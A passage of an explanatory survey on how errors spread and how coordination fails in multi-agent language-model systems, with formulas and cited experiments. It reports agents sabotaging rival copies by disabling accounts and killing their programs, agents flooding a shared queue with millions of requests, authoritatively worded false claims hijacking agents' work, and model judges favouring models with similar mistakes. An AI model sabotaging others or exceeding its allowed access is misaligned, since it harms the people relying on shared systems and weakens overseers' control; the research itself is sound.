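These rates are so high partly because the claim was in an agent's instructions, which models learn to obey. When the researchers instead inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and stated it plainly, it affected the finished work in at most 12% of runs in 17 of the 18 combinations of framework and task, and in 47% of runs in the other. When they presented it as company policy, it affected the work in 85% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the figure was 32% to 52%. Presenting it as an urgent security fix was about as effective.

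The wording of a claim can matter more than how the agents are connected. The links were the same in both conditions, but the authoritative wording made agents far more likely to adopt the claim. LangGraph and CrewAI also had very different results even though both connect agents in a star, which shows how much depends on what a lead agent does with its workers' messages.

The later an error is corrected, the more work has to be redone. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step, the agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of work that relied on the error, compared with 3.9 at the sixth step. These figures don't measure whether the agents would accept the correction. In the contract review, someone who finds the 180-day clause late has to correct the cost estimate, the recommendation and any other document that used the 30-day figure.

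### Why a central agent's mistake counts for more

So far an agent either holds a claim or doesn't. When agents estimate a number, such as the cost of leaving the contract, they can also move part of the way towards one another. The statistician Morris DeGroot described this in 1974 with a model in which each agent repeatedly replaces its estimate with a weighted average:

$$b_i(t+1) = \sum_j W_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

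Here $b_j(t)$ is agent $j$'s estimate at round $t$, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives it. Each agent's weights, including the one it gives itself, add up to 1.

Suppose a lead reviewer gives half the weight to its own estimate and splits the other half equally among three followers. Each follower gives half the weight to the lead's estimate and half to its own. The correct cost is $100,000. All three followers start with that figure, but the lead starts with $112,000. After one round, the lead's estimate is half of $112,000 plus half of $100,000, or $106,000. Each follower does the same calculation, so all four now agree on $106,000 and their estimates don't change in later rounds.

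The lead's error of 12 shifts the group's answer by 6, because the lead has half the weight in the final consensus. With equal weights, the error would shift the answer by 3. Each follower has one sixth of the weight, so the same error from a follower would shift the answer by 2.

The lead doesn't have to be stubborn to have this much influence. It gives its three followers combined as much weight as each follower gives the lead. With 100 followers instead of three, the lead would still carry half the final weight, and each follower would carry half of one percent.

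Statisticians can express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted, independent estimates that would be as accurate as the group's weighted one. If agent $i$ carries weight $w_i$ in the consensus, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Together, the lead and its three followers are as accurate as 3 independent estimates. With 100 followers, the group is as accurate as just under 4, so the extra 97 followers add less accuracy than one more independent estimate would.

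*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) provides some evidence of this effect in people. It describes an experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola in which connected groups made difficult estimates. Groups with central members moved away from the truth as they converged, while groups without them moved towards it. The second result shows that mutual influence doesn't always harm a group. The most accurate people were the least willing to change their estimates, so in groups without a centre, the others tended to move towards them.

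DeGroot's model assumes that agents take in everything they receive. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that language-model agents don't, because their contexts are limited and some sources stand out more than others. It therefore distinguishes the messages an agent could see from those that influence it.

Their model first gives each source $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ for each reader $i$. The score is the share of the reader's messages that come from the source, multiplied by the source's "social power", which is higher for agents whose messages reach other well-connected agents. A parameter called the context width, $\beta$, then turns the scores into weights:

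$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}}$$

Suppose a reviewer has three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At $\beta = 1$, the weights equal the scores. At $\beta = 0.2$, the weights become 92%, 7% and 1%, so the top source gets almost all the weight. At $\beta = 4$, the weights are nearly equal, at 37%, 33% and 30%.

In the experiments, the researchers set the context width themselves. The software showed each agent only the messages from the smallest set of peers whose weights added up to at least 90%. In the example with $\beta = 0.2$, the reviewer would see only one of its three colleagues' messages. The results therefore apply to systems that filter messages by the sender's prominence. They don't show how widely a language model spreads its attention when it can read everything.

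Liu and colleagues prove that if everyone's top source is the same agent and the width is narrow enough, the group's effective sample size is at most 8, however many agents it has. As the width grows, and if links run both ways, it approaches

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of agents that agent $i$ hears from. For five fully connected agents this is 5, so the group uses everyone's information fully. For a star with four workers it is only 3.2. Showing agents more messages can't remove the lead agent's advantage, because each worker still has only the lead to listen to. The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson had proved a more general version of this point in 2010 for groups that follow DeGroot's rule. A growing group reaches the truth only if every single agent's influence shrinks towards zero.

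The experiments used groups of agents running on Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, each of 24 agents had a different clue to a shared problem, and the researchers placed a confidently wrong agent at the centre of the network. Widening the context raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In Werewolf, a game in which 16 players try to identify a hidden enemy, the enemy was the misleading source at the centre, and widening the context raised accuracy from near zero by 61 percentage points.

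Removing the misleading source stopped the groups from collapsing at narrow widths. In these tasks, narrow contexts determined whether one agent's error could take over the group, but they did not create the error. An "equalizer" that limits how much attention any one agent can attract also prevented most of the loss.

Putting stronger agents at the centre can improve a group's results. In another task, agents had to choose colours that differed from those of their neighbours. Each group mixed stronger and weaker agents, and only their positions changed. Groups with the stronger agents at the centre had 1.5 fewer conflicts than groups with them at the edge when there were 8 agents, and 10.6 fewer when there were 50. For the contract review, this suggests using the most reliable model as the lead agent and checking its work more carefully than any other agent's.

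### Whether fewer connections make a group more accurate

Links between agents can spread both errors and correct findings, so removing some links might make a group more reliable but slower to learn. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to study this trade-off among scientists and found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

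*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors who choose between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor treats 1,000 patients with the drug they think is better, then updates their belief about the new drug using their own results and their neighbours'.

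When doctors choose between an old drug and a new one, they learn nothing from using the old drug if they already know how well it works. If an unlucky run of results leads every doctor to believe the new drug is worse, they all stop using it and produce no further evidence that could correct the mistake. In a fully connected group, everyone sees the unlucky run at once. In a ring, where each doctor hears from only two neighbours, some doctors miss it and keep testing the new drug, and their results can later persuade the others to use it again.

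The doctors share all their data, not just their choices, so this is not an information cascade. Sharing the evidence behind each choice is therefore not always enough to prevent a lasting mistake. The group also has to keep collecting evidence about the option it has rejected.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of fewer links appears only when learning is hard. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time and disappeared when it worked 52.5% of the time or more. The advantage was smaller with more doctors and larger when the doctors treated fewer patients in each round, because small samples are more often misleading.

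With 100 doctors and the original 50.1% drug, the fully connected group settled on the better drug in 99.12% of simulations and took 20 rounds on average. The ring did so in every simulation but took 1,977 rounds. Few people would accept a process nearly a hundred times slower to avoid a 0.88% chance of error, particularly when the drugs are so similar that choosing the wrong one does little harm.

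Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called reducing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation" in a 2016 draft. In the published paper, they conclude more cautiously that the benefit may be real in small groups with little data and similar options. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) reports a similar pattern from 10,000 simulations of each network tested. Only fully connected groups working on the harder problems agreed on a wrong answer.

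Other models give different results because their agents use social information differently. In *Network Structure and Collective Intelligence in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2020), agents in denser networks settled on the best option faster and more often. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) compared two ways of copying on the same difficult search problem. Networks that spread information slowly did better when agents copied the best performer they could see, while fast networks did better when agents followed the majority.

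Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, add that agents can work together on solutions that none would have found alone. In their model, slow networks do better when agents mostly copy, and fast networks when agents mostly collaborate. Akçakır and colleagues also found that groups whose members only copied often did worse than the same individuals working independently.

Experiments with people have not settled the question either, but in an influential one, faster networks did better. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) asked groups of 16 people to search a hidden landscape for the highest point. Over 15 rounds, each person chose a location, learned its score and saw the choices and scores of three neighbours. Some networks connected the group by shorter paths than others. Groups with shorter paths scored higher, even on complicated landscapes with many peaks, where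 an earlier simulation had predicted that they would do worse. Mason and Watts attributed this to people copying one another only partly and imprecisely, which kept the group exploring even while good solutions spread quickly.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated this experiment on the same eight networks with 16 language-model agents running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agents copied more than people did, choosing a point close to a neighbour's previous choice 77% of the time, compared with 54% for people. They were also worse at choosing whom to copy. People who copied more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), but this link was weaker among the agents (0.25).

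With the standard instructions, path length made no clear difference to the agents' scores. In almost every game, all 16 agents started at the exact centre of the map (7,677 of 7,680 first choices), so they learned nothing new from their neighbours' first results. When He and colleagues added one sentence telling agents to choose their first point at random, groups with shorter paths scored higher, as in the human experiment. The advantage came from finding good points sooner, and by the last round the networks no longer differed.

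The added sentence raised the average score by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while the best and worst networks differed by less than 3 points. The agents had all chosen the centre before they exchanged any messages, so changing the links between them could not have prevented that choice.

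## Why copies of one model make the same mistake without communicating

The 16 agents that began their search at the centre of the map were copies of one model with the same instructions. Copies with the same context differ only because the software picks each token with some randomness. If the model strongly favours a wrong answer, most copies will give that answer without exchanging any messages.

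Shared prompts and tools can also lead agents to make the same mistake. Hansen and Lee's Claude 3.5 Sonnet traders all bought on bad news after a change of colours in their instructions. Five contract reviewers that use the same search tool will all miss the appendix if the tool covers only the main text, even if they run on five different models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that one model's errors on different questions were correlated when every question in a run shared a random seed (the number that fixes the software's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. When the model sampled each answer independently, Ali detected no correlation.

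In August 2026, Anthropic reported several coincidences among its own agents. Thirty agents running the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The titles are good evidence of a shared cause, because agents in different runs had no contact with each other.

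In another of Anthropic's examples, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment. In this game, each player gains by betraying the others, but all do badly if everyone does it. This example is harder to interpret because the agents could talk to one another and might have agreed on the move or copied it.

Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than this, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude, but it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models paired with independent copies of themselves gave matching answers 27% of the time even when rewarded for differing, compared with 4% for people. When rewarded for matching, models succeeded 72% of the time and people 31%, so this similarity can also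 help agents coordinate without communicating.

### Why random variation doesn't cancel the error

Suppose a model judges contracts correctly 70% of the time. If its chance of being right is 70% on every contract, a majority of eleven copies is right about 92% of the time, as Condorcet's formula predicts. But its chance might be 90% on three-quarters of the contracts and only 10% on the rest, which hide a term in an appendix. The average is still 70%, but on the appendix contracts the wrong copies nearly always outvote the right ones, so adding more copies can't raise the majority's overall accuracy above 75%.

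On any one contract, these copies still err independently. Their errors are correlated across contracts, because a mistake by one copy suggests that the model tends to get that contract wrong.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found this pattern in Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from fifteen open-weight models before any communication. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder that varied from one answer to the next. The remainders were almost uncorrelated between copies, but the average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variation. For the median model, averaging the answers of 30 copies therefore reduced the error of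 a single copy by only 1.7%. Without the shared error, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

More randomness did not help much either. In four of the models, raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of answers, but they still centered on the same wrong value, and the team's error changed by about 1% at most.

### How many independent judgments a group is worth

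The loss from correlated errors has a simple formula. Suppose that $n$ agents each make an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the correlation between two agents' errors averages $\rho$. The variance of the group's average error combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, which average $\rho\sigma^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

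With $m$ independent agents, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of independent judgments:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it in the same way for right-or-wrong votes. With 25 agents and $\rho = 0.3$, it gives $25/8.2$, or about 3. As $n$ grows, the result approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation adding agents cannot raise it above about 3.3.

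| Agents | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.6$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Copies of the same model in the Fermi test had an error correlation of 0.906, so 30 of them were worth 1.1 independent agents.

### What the formula says about a majority vote

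The effective number describes how much an average varies. How often a majority is right also depends on how errors combine across three or more agents, so putting the effective number into Condorcet's formula doesn't predict it correctly.

Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. The formula gives 1.9 effective judgments, but the majority's accuracy could be anywhere from 55.3% to 84.7%:

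| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 55.3% | 0% | 44.1% | 0.6% | 55.3% |
| Best case | 40.6% | 44.1% | 0% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Three independent agents would get 78.4%, so correlated errors can make a majority vote more accurate. This can happen if all three agents fail together on a few cases and at least two are right on every other case.

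*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that, under a common statistical model of correlated voters, the majority's accuracy falls steadily as correlation rises if each voter is right more than half the time. Three models that made stock-trading calls had an error correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

The average correlation can also hide how often every agent is wrong. In those cases no vote can succeed, because no agent has proposed the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 language models on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of language models predicted only 2.3%. The gap is based on only 17 problems, so its size is uncertain.

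A low effective number is therefore a good reason to distrust a large panel's agreement, but it can't replace measuring how often the panel is right. It also doesn't measure any bias that all the agents share, since averaging doesn't reduce such a bias.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Different models also share many errors, though fewer than copies do. In the Fermi test, the correlation between answers from different models was 0.591.

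Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single model on 71.8%.

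Across this and two similar tasks, simulated panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The comparison favours people because the right answer was the one most of the human annotators chose.

Adding models brought little improvement. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that panels of 32 models were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes on right-or-wrong errors. The same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 votes when the goal was to reproduce how human opinion divided, so an effective number of votes applies only to the kind of error it was calculated from.

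More capable models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 130 models, using a measure of similarity that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own.

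The models in both studies are old, but newer studies also find high correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

These correlations don't explain why the models fail together. They may have learned from similar text, or the questions may be misleading or have wrong answer keys. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so wrong answer keys were not the main cause.

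Shared errors matter most when one agent checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. If a reviewer and a checker each accept 10% of false claims, independent errors would let 1% past both. With $\rho = 0.3$, the figure is 3.7%. Lowering the correlation doesn't help much if the individual error rates stay high. In one of their tests, pairs from different model families had a correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 within families, but still accepted 8.9% of false claims together, against 9.8%.

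### When everyone relies on the same system

Algorithmic monoculture is widespread reliance on one system. The term comes from the farming practice of planting a single crop. The common worry is that one unexpected shock could make every user fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that monoculture can do harm without a shock, even when the shared system is more accurate than what it replaces.

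In their model, two firms each hire one candidate in turn from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm must hire the next candidate on the same list, with the same mistakes. Using its own ranking would have given it an independent judgment of the remaining candidates. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if neither used it.

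The practical effect is less clear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in another model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. In a simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Part of that gap may arise because the models correctly ranked the same unsuitable applicants low.

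### How to tell a shared cause from herding

Agents that act alike can seem to be following one another when they are not. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents repeatedly chose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side won. They chose simultaneously and saw only their own record and which sides had won recently. In mixed groups, the choices of agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro were still correlated (0.22 to 0.25). The paper describes this as herding, but notes that agents could produce the same correlation just by sharing a rule for responding to past results. The evidence comes from a small pilot with one to three runs per setting.

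Researchers can separate the causes by running the agents with and without access to one another's messages, keeping the model, prompts, tools and documents the same. If the contract reviewers miss the appendix just as often when working alone, they share a flaw. If they find it alone but vote "safe" together, the other reviewers' messages have misled them.

The comparison should include both how often each agent is wrong and how often all of them are wrong at once. If five reviewers are each wrong 30% of the time and err independently, all five are wrong about 0.2% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the figure rises to 30%, although each reviewer's error rate is unchanged.

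Repeating the runs also helps distinguish a shared flaw from copying, as it did in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues. A shared flaw tends to produce the same mistake every time, while copying can produce a different one in each run. But copying can also amplify a shared leaning into the same result each time, so the agents still need to be tested alone.

Agents may also change their answers simply because they are asked again. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore compared agents that revised after seeing their peers' answers with agents that revised after seeing only their own. Both groups became slightly more accurate. Seeing peers' answers did not add to this gain, but it did make the agents agree more. The spread of answers shrank by almost 80% among agents that saw their peers' answers and nearly doubled among those that did not.

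To study error propagation, researchers can plant an error that no agent would produce alone. Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random codeword. Other agents could not have produced it from shared training, so its appearance in their output showed that it had spread through messages.

Agents that can't message one another may still see one another's choices. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, agents without any direct channel still matched one another's prices to the penny, because the prices appeared on a public listings board. A test of agents working alone also has to remove shared boards, files and memory that would reveal their choices to one another.

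## How loosely coordinated groups become unstable

Agents that react alike can repeat one another's mistakes, but they can also create a new mistake by all correcting the same one at once. This happened to the five reviewers who moved to the appendix together and then left it together. Researchers study this problem with a game called group binary search, in which players who can't communicate choose numbers that must add up to a hidden total.

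### How sensible corrections make an error grow

Suppose the hidden number is 60 and three agents each guess 30. Their guesses add up to 90, and all three learn that the sum is 30 too high. Any one of them could fix this by lowering its guess by 30, but all three do so, and the sum drops to 0, which is 60 too low. Each agent then adds 60, which brings the sum to 180, or 120 too high.

Let $e_t$ be the group's error in round $t$, meaning the sum of the guesses minus the hidden number. If each of $n$ agents corrects a share $g$ of the error, the next error is

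$$e_{t+1} = e_t - n\,g\,e_t = (1-ng)\,e_t$$

The error shrinks only when $1-ng$ lies between −1 and 1, which means that $ng$ must lie between 0 and 2.

| Total correction $ng$ | An error of 30 becomes | What happens over many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | The error shrinks steadily |
| 1 | 0 | The group succeeds at once |
| 1.5 | −15 | The group overshoots, but by less each time |
| 2 | −30 | The group swings back and forth forever |
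| 3 | −60 | The swings grow |

The more agents there are, the smaller the share of the error each one can safely correct. Three agents settle if each corrects less than 67% of the error, ten if each corrects less than 20%, and seventeen if each corrects less than 12%. An agent that doesn't know the size of its group can't work out a safe share. Even if it knows the size, it still has to guess how strongly the others will react.

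If the agents react unequally, with agent $i$ correcting a share $g_i$ of the error, the sum of these shares replaces $ng$. The group would therefore solve the game in one step if one agent corrected the whole error and the other two held still. Deciding which agent moves is the hard part, especially among copies of one model, which tend to make the same choice.

### How people and language models play

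*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people who had played the game in an earlier experiment. Groups of 2 to 17 players had 15 rounds to find each hidden number. They learned whether their sum was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learned by how much.

For the games with exact feedback, the researchers measured how much a group changed its sum in response to its error. A slope of −1 means the group corrected the whole error. On average, people corrected too little (−0.767), while the models corrected too much (−1.386).

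These slopes correspond to $-ng$ in the equation above. For people, each error would be about 0.23 times the last, so an error of 30 would fall to 7 and then to 1.6. For the models, each error would be −0.386 times the last, so the same error of 30 would become −11.6, then 4.5, then −1.7. The average model group should therefore overshoot but still settle within a few rounds. This slope can't explain why many groups were still missing the target in round 15.

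This may be partly because guesses must be whole numbers. Suppose two players' guesses add up to 1 less than the target. If both add 1, the total is 1 too high, and if both then subtract 1, it is 1 too low again. Each player's smallest change corrects the whole error, so $ng = 2$ even if both players corrected a smaller fraction of larger errors. They can stop overshooting only if one of them keeps its guess, which the models rarely did.

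The final errors support the rounding explanation for some models. In groups of two or three with exact feedback, DeepSeek-V3 failed in 29.5% of games, but its failed groups missed by only 1.2 on average. Mixed-model groups failed in 86.4% of these games, missing by an average of 1.5. Llama 3.3's failed groups missed by an average of 17, which is too much for rounding to explain. An average slope can hide groups that react much more strongly than the rest.

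People changed their guesses less often as they approached the target, especially in larger groups. The models often changed nearly every guess at first and were still changing most of them at the end. In games with exact feedback, 4% of people in small groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in large ones kept the same number throughout, but no model agent did. A player who keeps the same number makes the task easier for everyone else, because fewer players are then reacting to the same error.

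The table shows the share of games each kind of group solved. "Exact" means players learned the size of the error, and "direction" means they learned only its direction (too high or too low).

| Players | 2–3 players, exact | 2–3 players, direction | 4–7 players, exact | 4–7 players, direction | 10–17 players, exact | 10–17 players, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.7% | 86.4% | 64.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
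| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.5% | 93.2% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 97.7% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning step by step | 100% | 95.5% | 72.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 40.9% | 68.2% | 0% | 52.0% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Mixed models | 13.6% | 79.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0% | 20.0% |

Exact feedback helped people in groups of every size, but it often hurt the models by making their groups less stable. One likely reason is that when agents learn the sum is 30 too high, each has the same obvious correction to make and doesn't know what the others will do. If they all lower their numbers by 30, the group overshoots. An agent that knows only the direction of the error has to choose its own step size.

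Both DeepSeek models beat people in groups of four to seven when the models reasoned step by step, and DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to matching people in the largest groups, so the results don't support a general claim that models coordinate worse than people. But people learned more from experience. They needed 0.57 fewer rounds with each successive game when feedback was exact and 0.91 fewer when it was directional, while most models barely improved.

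Several simple remedies made little difference. Mixing models made the agents' guesses more varied but didn't improve results. Giving agents different sampling temperatures didn't improve results either. The researchers also told agents to develop a consistent role and to react less if the group kept overshooting. With exact feedback, these instructions slowed small groups running on DeepSeek-V3 from an average of 8.5 rounds to 10.6, but sped up those running on Llama 3.3 from 11.3 to 10.0.

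Training had a clearer effect. Maini and colleagues rewarded another model, Qwen2.5-14B, for keeping its previous guess when it gave a coherent reason. During training, its chance of keeping a guess rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Groups using versions of the model from the middle of training often solved the most games.

A simple calculation shows why holding still some of the time can work. Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of moving in each round, and each corrects the whole error when it moves. Exactly one agent moves in 39% of rounds, which solves the game. Nobody moves in 35% of rounds, which leaves the error unchanged, and two or more move in the remaining 26%. If all ten always moved, the error would grow ninefold each round until the limits on their guesses stopped it, while a wrong first sum would never change if none of them ever moved.

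### Whether thinking about the other players helps

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether prompts could give agents complementary roles. Groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents played with only directional feedback and without knowing the group's size. One set of groups received plain instructions. In a second set, each agent received a persona with a job, personality and values. In a third, agents received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl ran 200 groups of each kind.

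Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently, and those that also thought about the others differed even more. Riedl then measured how well the current guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error. After removing general trends over time, Riedl found no link in groups with plain instructions or personas alone. The link was clear when agents also considered the others, showing that their behaviour had become more organised as a group.

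Although the prompts changed how agents behaved, success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A further analysis estimated that thinking about others helped indirectly by making agents' behaviour more complementary, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.053$). In follow-up tests, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 achieved higher success rates with personas or with both changes.

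Two of the models failed in opposite ways. The small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept oscillating. Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes reasoned in endless loops as it tried to reconcile its own search with confusing feedback from the group. Riedl calls this looping "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". An agent that keeps modelling what the others think it will do may never choose a number.

Riedl also ran 7,150 preliminary games with groups of 3 to 15 agents. Each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%, perhaps because random differences stop identical agents from all moving together. Maini and colleagues found that temperature had little effect in their small groups, so this benefit may depend on the model or group size.

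The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the success rates in these studies are a poor guide to how current agents would play. The limit on $ng$ still applies to any group whose members react to the same error at the same time, however capable they are.

### Flooded queues, unmerged code and rival instructions

Working agents can overreact to a shared signal too. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

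An agent that asks more often improves its own chances if the others don't change, but when all the agents ask more often, none gains an advantage and the system must handle far more requests. Anthropic classes this as a failure of conformity, because similar agents chose the same tactic. It is also a failure of coordination, because the agents had no way to agree to take turns. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with agents that could make such an agreement, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would have helped.

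Agents that can communicate may still fail to coordinate. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game over 12 hours, with a forum and a shared code repository. Agents proposed changes as pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them into the main version. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents running on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. Many of the changes conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests.

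Newer models merged most of their work, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by keeping to their own files, so their agents hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. Assigning the agents set roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. All the groups produced bad games, so a high merge rate is weak evidence of a good product.

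Agents can also interfere with one another because their instructions conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Every model tested began to sabotage its rivals, for example by disabling their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their programs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents worked out by talking that they could not all carry out their instructions, and asked a human to intervene.

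Loose coordination can do much less damage when agents don't need one another's work. Anthropic compared separate agents looking for security flaws in software with a group of 45 that shared a forum. The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the group used four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. In the parts of the code that both searched, the group and the separate agents found a similar number of flaws per token. An agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil another agent's search, whereas two conflicting changes to the same file can't both be kept.

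### How common coordination failures are

The best-known classification of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed it from records of agents working in seven popular frameworks. They sorted failures into 14 types in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. *ToMAS* (2026) describes misalignment between agents as a failure to track, interpret or respond correctly to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions.

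That category accounted for 32.3% of the failures in 1,642 records, but it covers much more than agents ignoring one another. In its largest group, 13.2% of all failures, agents' actions didn't match their own reasoning. Agents drifted away from the task in 7.4% of all failures and carried on without asking for a needed clarification in 6.8%. They ignored another agent's input in only 1.9% and withheld information in 0.8%.

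How often a failure occurs is a poor measure of how much harm it does. In one example from Cemri and colleagues, a task failed after repeated attempts because of a single missing message. An agent had information about what kind of username a login required but didn't pass it to its supervising agent, which didn't request it.

MAST can't show how often loosely coordinated groups fail. As *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out, the systems it is based on shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of its failure types, such as a lost conversation history or a needlessly repeated step, assume that the agents share one process. Agents that work for different people and keep their own records can fail in ways that these systems could not. MAST's data also comes from old models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, so its percentages may not describe current systems.

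### What a 17-fold amplification of errors means

Kim and colleagues compared loose and tight coordination by testing a single agent and four types of group (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid) on six sets of tasks, with nine models and equal computing budgets. Their most striking result is an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, which does not mean that these agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

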